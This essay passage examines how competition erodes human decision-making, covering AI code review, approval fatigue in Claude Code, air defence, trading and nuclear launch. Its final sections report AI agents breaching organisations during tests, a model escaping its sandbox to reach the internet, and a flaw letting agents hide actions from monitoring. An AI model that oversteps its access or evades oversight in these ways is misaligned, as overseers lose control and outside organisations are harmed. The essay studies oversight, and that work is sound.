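Reverts, which undo earlier changes, usually because those changes broke something, fell slightly as a share of pull requests at He's company. That share should have risen if weaker review had let in many more bad changes. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers regard as essentially flat.

They also checked whether developers had to fix their AI-written changes soon afterwards. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so the extra fixes probably reflect busier developers.

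These results are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence about unnoticed bugs, security holes, or code that will be hard to maintain in two years. Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, against 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Without the company's records of reported bugs, the researchers could not tell whether those fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. The share of reverts also doesn't show the total number, which rose to about 1.4 times as many per developer.

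Even a complete count of defects would not show how valuable human review was. Quality could have held up because AI reviewers replaced the people, or because people had never caught much. He's data cannot separate these explanations. The second would suggest that the old rule had given less protection than it seemed to.

### What the AI companies report

The companies that sell AI coding tools report some of the highest shares of AI-written code. Microsoft's chief executive put his company's share at about 30% in April 2025. In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson gave a figure of 70–90% across the company (Fortune, 2026). By June, Anthropic said that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged and that its engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

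The companies reported all these figures themselves and benefit from impressive ones. A study in *Science*, which Fortune also cited, estimated that AI wrote about 29% of new American Python functions on the code-hosting site GitHub. Someone has to review eight times as much code even if it doesn't represent eight times as much useful work. An engineer who once spent 10% of the week on review would need 80% to read eight times as much at the same speed. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that some already see human review as a bottleneck.

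The rewrite of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, shows how much code one engineer can replace without reading all of it. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used an unreleased Claude model for much of the move from the programming language Zig to Rust. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, he ran four groups of 16 agents, which worked through 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. Two AI reviews checked each batch of changes before an agent saved it. The new code did not compile at first, and Claude spent about 12 more hours fixing some 1,600 errors.

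That is about three lines a second, day and night. At 500 lines an hour, a person would need about 27 working weeks to read the original code alone. Sumner could not have approved each change, so he worked on the loop, designing the process, watching it and changing it when it went too slowly. A translation also suits this arrangement better than most work, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Willison (2026), an independent developer, found signs of the Rust code inside the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and concluded that it was running on millions of devices. That is good evidence that the code works in ordinary use, but not that it has few hidden faults.

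### Approving an agent's requests

Developers also make smaller decisions while an agent is working. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for approval before running a command or modifying a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That figure alone does not show carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed before starting work, so they were willing to refuse when a request was worth considering.

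A better test of human review is to insert a bad request and see who refuses it. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Most of the testers' approvals were nominal, since they would apparently have agreed to almost anything.

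The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so the experiment may exaggerate how careless developers are at work. But they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change and published the results when announcing it.

Experience over months has a different effect from fatigue within a session. New users of Claude Code let it proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study. But experienced users also interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, according to the study's text as reposted by The Greek Courier (2026). They seem to be moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic cautions that some may just be changing a default they dislike.

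That can be sensible trust, if users know from experience which tasks the agent handles well and check more closely when a mistake would be serious. But other users have stopped making the decision and don't supervise the agent instead. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests.

On 14 August Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for individual and team customers. In this mode a second AI system checks each action and blocks those it considers risky. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users can still choose manual approval, and Anthropic recommends it for high-stakes changes to live systems.

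### Would AI reviewers do better?

In Anthropic's experiment, the AI check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers rejected only six that it had allowed. This is strong evidence that routine human approval was a poor safeguard against obvious dangers. But the comparison covered only dangerous commands, so a system that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

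Monperrus applies the same reasoning to code review. He argues that people approve AI-written code because it looks right and the tests pass, while careful reading takes too much effort. On this view, mandatory human review slows a team down without protecting it. He wants an independent agent to check most changes, with human review reserved for high-risk work, new designs and cases where someone must be legally accountable. His paper offers no new data, but figures from He support Monperrus's claim that the review queue grows and reviews become less thorough.

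The best test of whether AI reviewers are good enough is in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* by Yang, He and colleagues (2026). They gave AI reviewers the changes that had introduced 1,000 known bugs in public projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging, and people had found the rest later. The best AI reviewer listed the bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, up from 47.7% for a model released five months earlier.

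| | Bugs people caught in review | Bugs people missed in review | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Best AI reviewer | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Both | 100% | 64.2% | 82.1% |

The 50% for people comes from how the researchers chose the bugs, so it does not measure human skill. The more informative middle column shows that the AI found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that a human reviewer had missed. But it also missed a fifth of those that people had caught. Of 1,000 bugs, the AI alone would miss 281, while people and the AI together would miss 179, so removing the human reviewers would let through over 50% more. People were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and the AI was better at finding severe bugs.

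These results overstate the AI's ability in some respects. It did much worse on 800 bugs from a large company's private code, where finding the bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. It also did worse on larger changes, and AI had made changes larger at He's company. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which used a different set of bugs, the best AI reviewer caught only about a third. A team therefore cannot assume that a published score applies to its own code.

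False alarms matter too, because developers who learn to ignore an AI reviewer lose its benefit. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the changes AI reviewers suggested, a much lower rate than for human suggestions. Some of the rejected suggestions may have been right.

Anthropic has an AI reviewer read every proposed change to its code. The company estimated that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service, according to a passage quoted by skybrian. Its engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer would have helped, but about two-thirds of them would still have reached users.

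In that arrangement, Claude reviews code that Claude mostly wrote. Monperrus acknowledges that a model may miss the same kinds of mistakes when reviewing code as when writing it, and suggests requiring several different models to agree. Yang's benchmark cannot show how serious this problem is, because its code changes date from 2015 onwards and people probably wrote most of them.

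## Does competition predictably remove human decisions?

At the company in He's study, managers asked for more output, and people reviewed a smaller share of the changes, although nobody had proposed ending review. Several writers think people generally lose decisions to machines this way. They argue that when rivals gain by acting sooner, each will stop waiting for human approval, even if the machines make worse decisions and everyone would be better off if nobody had automated.

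### Advocates and sceptics

According to Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, former deputy defence secretary Robert Work said in March 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions to machines only where events move faster than humans can react, as in cyber warfare. He conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider. He also asked how it should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make faster but bad decisions.

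Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's 2012 directive, warned in Foreign Policy (2018) of a "flash war", the military counterpart of a flash crash. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) explains how competition could lead to one. A state that automates and reacts faster makes its rivals less secure, so they automate too. No state gains a lasting advantage, but the fighting speeds up until leaders can no longer limit or end it. Traders face the same pressure, but a regulator can pause trading for all of them at once, and no one has that authority over states.

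*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme scenario. Governments program "red lines" into their drone forces, one side's drones cross a line, and the automatic response crosses a more serious one, until the fighting becomes a world war. The paper doesn't estimate how likely this is.

Other writers apply the argument to AI in general. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), replacing human managers comes to seem inevitable, even though nobody wants to surrender authority, because firms that refuse fall behind. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an economy that keeps growing while people make a shrinking share of its decisions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that companies that automate junior work stop training the people who could later check the machines.

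Scharre denies that there is an AI arms race. Scholars usually reserve that term for military spending that grows abnormally fast, and he cited an estimate that AI research accounted for about 0.7% of the American defence budget in 2020. He prefers the term "security dilemma", a situation in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe.

Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 directive, doubts that military competition leads so directly to automation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he argues that armed forces want weapons that work and that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, expect market forces to keep people in control of most commercial AI, because poorly controlled systems make too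 many expensive mistakes. Their argument excludes military AI.

### A game with two players

The advocates' reasoning resembles a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two rivals each choose whether to keep human approval or automate. If both keep approval, each scores 3. If both automate, each scores 2. If only one automates, it scores 4 and the other scores 1.

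The table gives one player's score. In the last column, each side that automates also pays 2 for accidents caused by its own machines.

| What the rival does | Keep approval | Automate | Automate and pay for own accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps approval | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Automates | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Without the accident charge, whatever the rival does, each side scores higher by automating. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival automates. Both sides therefore automate and score 2 each, although each would score 3 if both held back. A promise of restraint doesn't help unless someone can enforce it, because each side would gain by breaking it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about companies that replace workers with AI.

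With the charge, keeping approval is better in both rows, because it yields 3 instead of 2 in one and 1 instead of 0 in the other. The rivals still compete and the machine is just as fast, but each side is now charged for its own mistakes.

Now suppose each side's accidents do the same 2 points of harm, but to the rival. If the rival keeps approval, automating is still better, scoring 4 against 3 for keeping approval. If the rival automates, automating is better again, scoring 0 against minus 1. Both sides therefore automate, and each scores 0. The accidents are the same as before, but the people deciding whether to automate no longer have a reason to avoid them.

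Automating is worth 1 extra point in this game, so a side keeps human approval only if it bears more than half of the 2-point loss from accidents. This condition is harder to meet with more competitors. In a market of five firms that share accident losses equally, each firm would bear only 0.4 points of the loss it causes.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe how American garment factories, meatpackers and steamboat operators once competed by neglecting safety because workers and customers bore most of the harm. They argue that these races ended when regulation made the companies pay for it. They also think poor safety contributed to the failures of two self-driving car efforts, Uber's and Cruise's. They treat social media as a counterexample because it is much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm.

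The game is crude, and its numbers are invented. It has one round, whereas real rivals meet repeatedly and can punish each other. It also leaves out the option trading firms chose after accidents, which was to automate with tighter limits. Knight Capital paid for its own mistake and nearly went bankrupt, yet neither it nor its competitors went back to approving orders by hand, because a firm that traded at human speed would have lost far more than one point.

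### The nine cases side by side

| Case | Speed pressure | Written rule requiring a human decision? | What changed | How fast | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark | Deadline, about 6 s in Phalanx's range | No, the captain chose the mode | A sister ship used automatic mode in 1991; wider practice unknown | Within 4 years | Captains |
| Aegis | Deadline and possible saturation | Guidance favoured people but allowed automatic fire | Computers took over some identification; people probably still fired in both accidents | No clear fall, 1983–2024 | Navy and captains |
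| Patriot | Deadline for ballistic missiles | Yes, a 1984 instruction against automatic mode | Largely automatic by 2003, then outside approval for each shot | 19 years, then a quick reversal | Army, then Air Force |
| Rocket and vehicle defences | Deadline, from under a second to about half a minute | Yes for land-based Phalanx, not for vehicles | Little, since no one had done the job by hand | From first use | Armies and designers |
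| Drones and US policy | Mainly jamming | US policy requires "appropriate" judgment; it doesn't bind Ukraine or Russia | Software steers the final approach | About 2 years from 2023 | Ukrainian and Russian forces |
| Electronic trading | Race | The exchange's own rules, no statute | Computers replaced specialists | Mostly 2005–2009 | Exchange, SEC and trading firms |
| Trading accidents | Race, with losses growing every second | No | Automatic limits, but no return to approval | Weeks to 4 years | SEC and exchanges |
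| Nuclear launch | Deadline, roughly 3–8 min | Yes | Computers took over parts of warning; leaders kept the decision | No known removal since the 1960s | National leaders |
| AI-written code | Backlog and demand for output | Yes, in many teams | Unreviewed changes rose from 11% to 32% at one company | About 2 years | Managers and developers |

Human decision-making clearly eroded in trading, in code review and, until 2003, in the use of Patriot. Drones are a partial case, because a person still marks the target. Defences against rockets had no human decision-making to erode. The records for Phalanx and Aegis are too thin to show a trend. Leaders kept the decision to use nuclear weapons.

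Trading is the only case with clear erosion that closely matches the game. Firms watched one another, copied every gain in speed and left slower traders to pay part of the cost. The company in the code study may also have feared its competitors, but its records show only that its managers wanted more output. The Army relied on Patriot's automatic mode mainly because ballistic missiles left little time and the 1991 war had made it confident in the system.

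A written rule does not reliably predict whether human decisions survive. The Army's instruction against automatic mode gave way, while the requirements for human approval of land-based Phalanx and nuclear launch survived. The last column is more informative. In the nuclear and New York Stock Exchange cases, the rule lasted while the people who benefited from it could defend it. The leaders who could have automated nuclear launch would have given up their own power by doing so. The Exchange automated its displayed prices in the year it stopped belonging to its members, many of whom worked on the floor.

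Who bears the consequences of mistakes may also explain some of the cases. After Patriot missiles killed three airmen, the Air Force, whose own pilots flew in the same airspace, took away the crews' freedom to fire. By contrast, a developer who approves a careless code change may never deal with the resulting fault, and it is often hard to prove that better review would have caught it. These few examples were chosen after the event, so they are only suggestive.

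### Would a war behave like a market?

The Flash Crash supports one part of Scharre's analogy, because programs reacting to each other moved prices faster than people could understand. But the exchanges could pause trading and cancel the worst trades afterwards. A government cannot cancel a missile strike, so a flash war would be worse than a crash, and commanders have a stronger reason to avoid it.

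Physical weapons also move more slowly than orders to buy shares. Scharre said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that an exchange of missile salvoes might take several hours and a ground invasion at least days. He thought it might be 30 or 40 years before large forces fight a war mostly at machine speed. He made an exception for cyberspace, where attacks can unfold in seconds and machines are already in their native environment. Leaders in a conventional war might therefore have longer to think than a president facing a nuclear warning, though they might not know what their own machines were doing.

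None of the nine cases includes a flash war, but two contain a small part of one. In 2003 an F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar, and in 2018 Israeli tanks fired after a false alarm by Iron Dome. In both cases, people apparently acted because they misread what a machine had done. A human decision therefore doesn't necessarily stop escalation, which weakens the idea that automation alone is the danger.

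### Reasons to automate without a rival

Short flight times explain automatic vehicle defences better than competition does. A grenade fired at close range arrives before anyone can respond, even if the attacker has automated nothing, so the tank crew still couldn't stop it if both armies promised to keep human approval. Competition matters over longer periods, since missile builders try to shorten the defender's time. But if flight time is the main cause, we would expect automatic fire to be limited to cases where a person has too little time to decide. Scharre wrote in 2021 that it was mostly limited to such cases, in the close defence of ships, bases and vehicles.

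Saturation, when threats arrive faster than people can handle them, is a separate reason to remove human decisions. The Arms Control Association's review of Scharre's *Army of None* distinguishes it from the fear that rivals will deploy autonomous weapons first. Saturation influenced the design of Aegis, but neither Gettysburg nor the Patriot crews of 2003 faced it when they fired on friendly aircraft. Volume matters more for trades and code changes, but the machines that replaced people there also created much of it.

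An organisation might automate to save money even without a rival. Altmann and Sauer describe autonomous weapons as part of an older military habit of replacing labour with machines, especially for dull or dangerous work. Decimal pricing gave stock dealers a similar reason to cut costs. Competition forces firms to pursue such savings faster, which makes its effect difficult to separate from that of cost-cutting.

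Altmann and Sauer foresaw in 2017 that autonomy would protect drones from jamming, but they expected the delay in the radio link to matter "much more". Both armies' use of fibre-optic cables suggests that jamming has so far mattered more in the war in Ukraine.

Better accuracy would be the most welcome explanation for removing human decisions, because nobody would lose by handing them over. It is somewhat plausible for code, where Anthropic's automatic check stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. It fits Patriot badly, since Army tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks. Horowitz suggests that armies might still trust such a machine because people tend to overrate new technology, which can lead them to hand over decisions early without good reason. After failures they tend to distrust it, sometimes for longer than they should, and may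 then keep decisions for equally bad reasons.

These explanations overlap, and nine cases are too few to separate their effects. But speed alone poorly predicts whether humans keep a decision. Presidents have kept the nuclear launch decision for decades, though they may have only three minutes to make it, while human review of code changes weakened within two years even though the typical change can wait until the next day.

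### How cases get into the histories

People write about automation when it replaces someone or goes wrong, and rarely about an officer who approved shots by hand for 20 years without incident. Suppose 100 kinds of decision come under speed pressure, and people lose 30 of them and keep 70. If historians write about 90% of the losses but only 10% of the rest, their books will contain 27 decisions that people lost and 7 that they kept. A reader would conclude that machines take over nearly 80% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

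In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems with automated features and examined in detail four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They found that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision, in roles they called "minimal but impossibly complex". The study is good evidence of how people lose control, and the Patriot investigations support it. But it cannot show how often this happens, because it covers only systems that already had automation and concentrates on failures. Bode and Watts reject the idea that more autonomy in weapons is inevitable.

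The nine cases are not a random sample either. Stark, Vincennes, Patriot and Knight are famous because they went wrong. People cite nuclear launch for the opposite reason, as an example of restraint. That case is biased too, because a launch on a false alarm might have left few people to record the mistake. Surviving stories such as Petrov's may therefore make human judgment look more reliable than it was.

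A fairer test would list decisions made under time pressure before anyone knew the result, then follow all of them. For air defence, this would mean recording how long crews spent in each operating mode and who authorised every shot. Navies and armies hold some of this information but publish little of it, so there can be almost no public evidence that people still control a weapon every day.

### What survives, and what a critic could answer

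Competition is likely to remove human decisions when many rivals can copy the same gain in speed and others bear much of the harm. This prediction is consistent with the nuclear case, which contradicts the broader claim that competition always removes them. Trading fits the prediction closely and code review fits it partly. In both, the change took only a few years once it had begun in earnest.

Even without a race, when the time available for a decision is shorter than a person needs to make one, designers will either move the human judgment earlier or leave the target undefended. This is a safer prediction than a flash war because it follows from comparing those two times.

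Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, agree that human judgment moves into design and policy as autonomy grows. They blame the loss of control on organisations that let people's roles change without a plan, so they think better design could prevent it. But moving judgment earlier protects it only if the earlier stage isn't rushed. Scharre describes how a funding deadline, rather than an enemy, put pressure on testers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, so they completed only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

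Supporters of the claim that competition predictably removes human decisions can object that the important test, a war between two powerful states using large numbers of autonomous weapons, has not happened yet. Armies often change their methods only when a war forces them to. In some cases where the rule appears to have held, human approval may also be only nominal.

They can also argue that nuclear restraint depends on conditions that could change. Horowitz thinks that states confident they could retaliate have less reason to automate dangerously, and he doubts that AI will soon make missile submarines easy to find. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automatic launch might appeal to a weaker nuclear state losing ground. The American and Soviet record gives little guidance on how such a state would behave.

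Sceptics object, more basically, that there may have been less human control to lose. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that people have never normally required human control when delegating to machines, and gives the autopilot as an example. The claim is too broad, given the Army's 1984 instruction, the rules for nuclear launch and the approval settings of many software teams, but it is right about most of the air-defence systems, whose designers included an automatic mode from the beginning.

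## What slowed or reversed the removal of human decisions

After automatic Patriot missile systems mistakenly killed three airmen in 2003, the US Air Force brought back human approval, requiring one of its own controllers to approve every shot. After a faulty trading program lost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, American stock exchanges offered firms kill switches to limit the harm such programs could do, but let them keep trading without a person approving each order.

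| Brake | Example | How long | Effect on human decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses to one's own side | Outside approval for each Patriot shot | 2003 to at least 2017 | Restored |
| One authority over the whole venue | Halts across the US stock market | Current rules since 2013 | None, limits damage |
| Legal liability | US market access rule | Since 2011 | None, limits damage |
| Training and service culture | Navy crews on Aegis ships | Since 1983, on thin evidence | Mostly kept |
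| Built-in delay | Exchanges that slow or batch orders | Years to decades | None, slows the machines |
| Agreement between rivals | US–China statement on nuclear launch | Since 2024 | Added a promise to existing practice |
| Removing the need to hurry | Missile submarines, fibre-optic drones | Since 1960 and 2024 | Kept or restored |

### Losses, liability and training

Losses changed who had the authority to fire only when the victims belonged to the side that controlled the weapon. The USS Vincennes killed about 290 people, nearly a hundred times as many as Patriot killed in 2003, but none of them were American. The Navy corrected its guidance and displays, but captains kept their authority to fire. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot and whose pilots flew in front of it, had the motive and the power to act.

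Losses can also make a force loosen its checks on firing. The 37 deaths on the USS Stark led the Navy to tell captains that they need not wait for an opponent to shoot first. Commanders want more checks before firing after a friendly-fire accident and fewer after a missile gets through, so the checks a force ends up with depend partly on which happened last.

Legal liability has mostly produced better limits on machines. The market access rule penalises brokers for inadequate controls, and the cheapest way to comply is an automatic block. A European rule comes closer to restoring a human decision, because a named person must authorise any order a firm still wants to send after a limit has blocked it. The requirement covers a small fraction of orders, but they are the ones most likely to be mistakes.

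Training lasts only as long as an organisation keeps funding it. The Navy's staffing and guidance seem to have kept the decision to fire Aegis missiles in human hands for four decades. The Army tested a better course for Patriot crews and liked the results, but then hardly used it.

### The 350-microsecond delay

An exchange can slow trading for everyone who uses it, which no single trading firm can do. The best-known example is IEX, an American trading venue that opened in 2013 and became a full exchange in 2016. It sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable. The cable and the rest of the route delay each order by 350 microseconds.

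IEX's delay works because the exchange receives prices from other exchanges without the added delay and uses them to adjust certain customers' orders. A delay that applied equally to every message would achieve little, because messages would leave the cable in the order they entered it.

Suppose buyers elsewhere are bidding $10.00 for a share and sellers are asking $10.02, and an investor has told IEX to buy at the midpoint, $10.01. The quotes then fall to $9.98 and $10.00. A fast firm sees this first and tries to sell to the investor at $10.01. While its order is travelling through the cable, IEX moves the investor's price to the new midpoint, $9.99, so the firm misses out on the two cents a share it hoped to make.

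Investors who post ordinary orders at a fixed price get no such help, because their cancellations go through the same cable as the incoming orders they are trying to avoid. In 2020 the SEC let IEX offer another type of order, which the exchange reprices when its formula predicts that the market is about to move. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, sued to overturn the approval and lost in 2022.

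The IEX delay has lasted, but it has not spread far. The SEC had to reinterpret Regulation NMS in 2016 so that a quote behind a delay of less than a millisecond could count as "immediate" and be protected. NYSE American, a smaller sister exchange of the NYSE, copied the delay in 2017 and dropped it in 2019. IEX handles only a few per cent of American share trading.

IEX's delay also does not bring people back into trading decisions, because a person needs about 700 times as long just to press a button. The delay protects slower machines, and the investors who use them, from faster ones.

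### Trading in batches

Budish, Cramton and Shim, who measured the race between Chicago and New Jersey, proposed a more radical change in the same 2015 paper. Exchanges would stop processing orders one at a time and hold auctions at short, regular intervals, such as every tenth of a second. They would collect orders during each interval without displaying them, then execute all trades at the single price where supply meets demand.

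Being slightly faster would then rarely matter. If auctions take place every τ seconds, a firm that is δ seconds faster than another has an advantage only when news arrives in the last δ seconds before an auction, which happens in a fraction δ/τ of cases. With a lead of 100 microseconds and an auction every tenth of a second, that fraction is one in 1,000.

The auction also makes firms compete on price instead of speed. If someone is offering shares at $100.00 when news raises their value to $100.10, the first firm to arrive in continuous trading buys them at $100.00. In an auction, several firms have time to send orders, and each has to outbid the others to be sure of getting the shares. The price rises towards $100.10, and most of the gain goes to the seller.

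Exchanges have little reason to switch to auctions on their own. They sell fast connections and data to firms that compete on speed, so ending that competition would reduce their income. An exchange that switched while its competitors kept trading continuously might also lose customers who wanted to trade at once. As with a pause in weapons development, the change is easier if everybody makes it together.

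### Why Taiwan gave up its auctions

Taiwan's stock exchange already used batch auctions, which it had adopted long before anyone proposed them as a cure for speed races. It shortened the interval between auctions over the years, reaching five seconds in 2014. BloombergQuint's *Taiwan Rolls Out New Trading System at Precisely Wrong Time* cites the exchange as saying that by 2020 it was the only major market running such auctions throughout the trading day.

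With five seconds between auctions, someone at a screen had time to see a price and send an order, and a lead of 100 microseconds would matter in about one auction in 50,000. Nothing required a person to place the order, but traders who placed their own were at much less of a disadvantage than in New York.

The exchange switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020, after nearly ten years of study. In The Taiwan Monthly's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024), the exchange lists efficiency and transparency as its aims. When it announced the switch beforehand, it also noted that major capital markets already traded continuously. No accident or scandal seems to have prompted the change. Taiwan wanted to work like other markets, which is a kind of competitive pressure even if no other market was trying to beat it.

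The exchange kept some checks, including auctions at the opening and close, when a single price for many orders is most useful. It also delays matching in a stock if the next trade would be more than 3.5% away from the stock's average price over the previous five minutes.

Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) found that the change had helped investors. The number of shares on offer near the current price more than doubled, and in the most heavily traded stocks it rose four- or fivefold. The gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. But Citadel Securities profits from continuous trading, and it was still fighting IEX's new order type in court when it published the paper.

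Any study of the switch is hard to interpret because the change came in the middle of the pandemic crash, on a day when Taiwan's main index fell 3.7%. Trading costs rose around the world that month and fell as the panic passed, so comparing the weeks before and after could make continuous trading look better or worse than it was. The exchange reported that average daily trading in 2020 exceeded NT$200 billion for the first time, but trading by individuals boomed in many countries that year.

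Researchers in Taiwan have argued both for and against continuous trading. More frequent matching may attract better-informed traders, whose orders move prices towards the right level sooner. Continuous trading may also bring the wasteful race for speed that Budish and his colleagues described. Citadel's figures on depth and prices are not enough to settle the question, because an ordinary investor can get a good price in a market where firms are also spending heavily to be first.

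The auctions show that a built-in delay can work for decades across an entire national market. But the exchange that set the delay could easily remove it without anyone first showing that it was failing.

### Removing the need to hurry

Some of the most durable measures that kept decisions with humans did so without slowing anything down. Missile submarines let a president wait out a doubtful warning, and fibre-optic cables let drone operators steer until impact. Israel rerouted airliners in 2012, which left Iron Dome's crews with less to check before a launch.

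These measures avoid the problem in the two-player game, because neither side has to give up an advantage and hope that its rival does the same. A navy that buys longer-range interceptors gets a better defence and more time to decide. The drawback is cost, and the gain may last only until someone builds a faster attacker.

No equivalent exists for a speed race, where all the time pressure comes from the other competitors. The remaining options are an authority that can slow everyone, an agreement, or a competitor that stops on its own.

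### AI companies that stopped alone

AI companies tried all three in 2026. The human decisions were about model development, such as whether a new model is safe enough to train further or to use for building the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company delegating a growing share of this development work to its own models. If the trend went far enough, a system would design its successor without people, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

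Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February it rewrote that policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, and Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the moment to a yellow flag in a motor race, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

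A second OpenAI pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments. They found several, including previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked.

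The pause ended with stronger containment but no new rule about what a person must approve. The trading controls after Knight were similar in that respect. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

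No incident prompted Anthropic's longest delay. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the next generation needed better alignment and security than Anthropic then had. The old pledge would have required a pause in much the same situation. Amodei also wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay appears to go further than the revised policy demanded.

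A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which will recover some of the lost time. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites a recent METR estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a year that included six weeks without any progress would still bring about 1.8 times the previous year's gains.

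Outsiders also cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, that the company alone decides when it is ready, and that it released new products on time throughout the autumn. It concedes that something probably did move, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk under securities law. That disclosure is therefore some of the best evidence that the pause was real.

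Companies lost less by stopping alone than they would in the two-player game. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though funds had to buy the stock that day because an index was adding it. Amodei has also argued that safety practices help companies recruit staff, which pushes rivals to copy them. Still, the stops lasted between 11 days and a few months, and each company chose when to start again.

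Anthropic added one measure that could outlast the training delay. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Unlike the exchanges' delays, two weeks is long enough for people to examine a system and argue about it. But *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the waiting period as experimental and mentions no requirement that anyone approve the model when it ends.

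### Stopping together

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask for an immediate pause.

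OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised a coordinated voluntary pause with his staff in September, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. The four biggest AI labs endorsed the idea over nine hours that day, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the next morning. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all agreed in public.

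Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the public exchange amounted to an agreement to offer customers less, in breach of antitrust law. The subscribers do not object to any company slowing down by itself. Legal liability restrained trading firms, but in this case the companies could be held liable for restraining themselves together.

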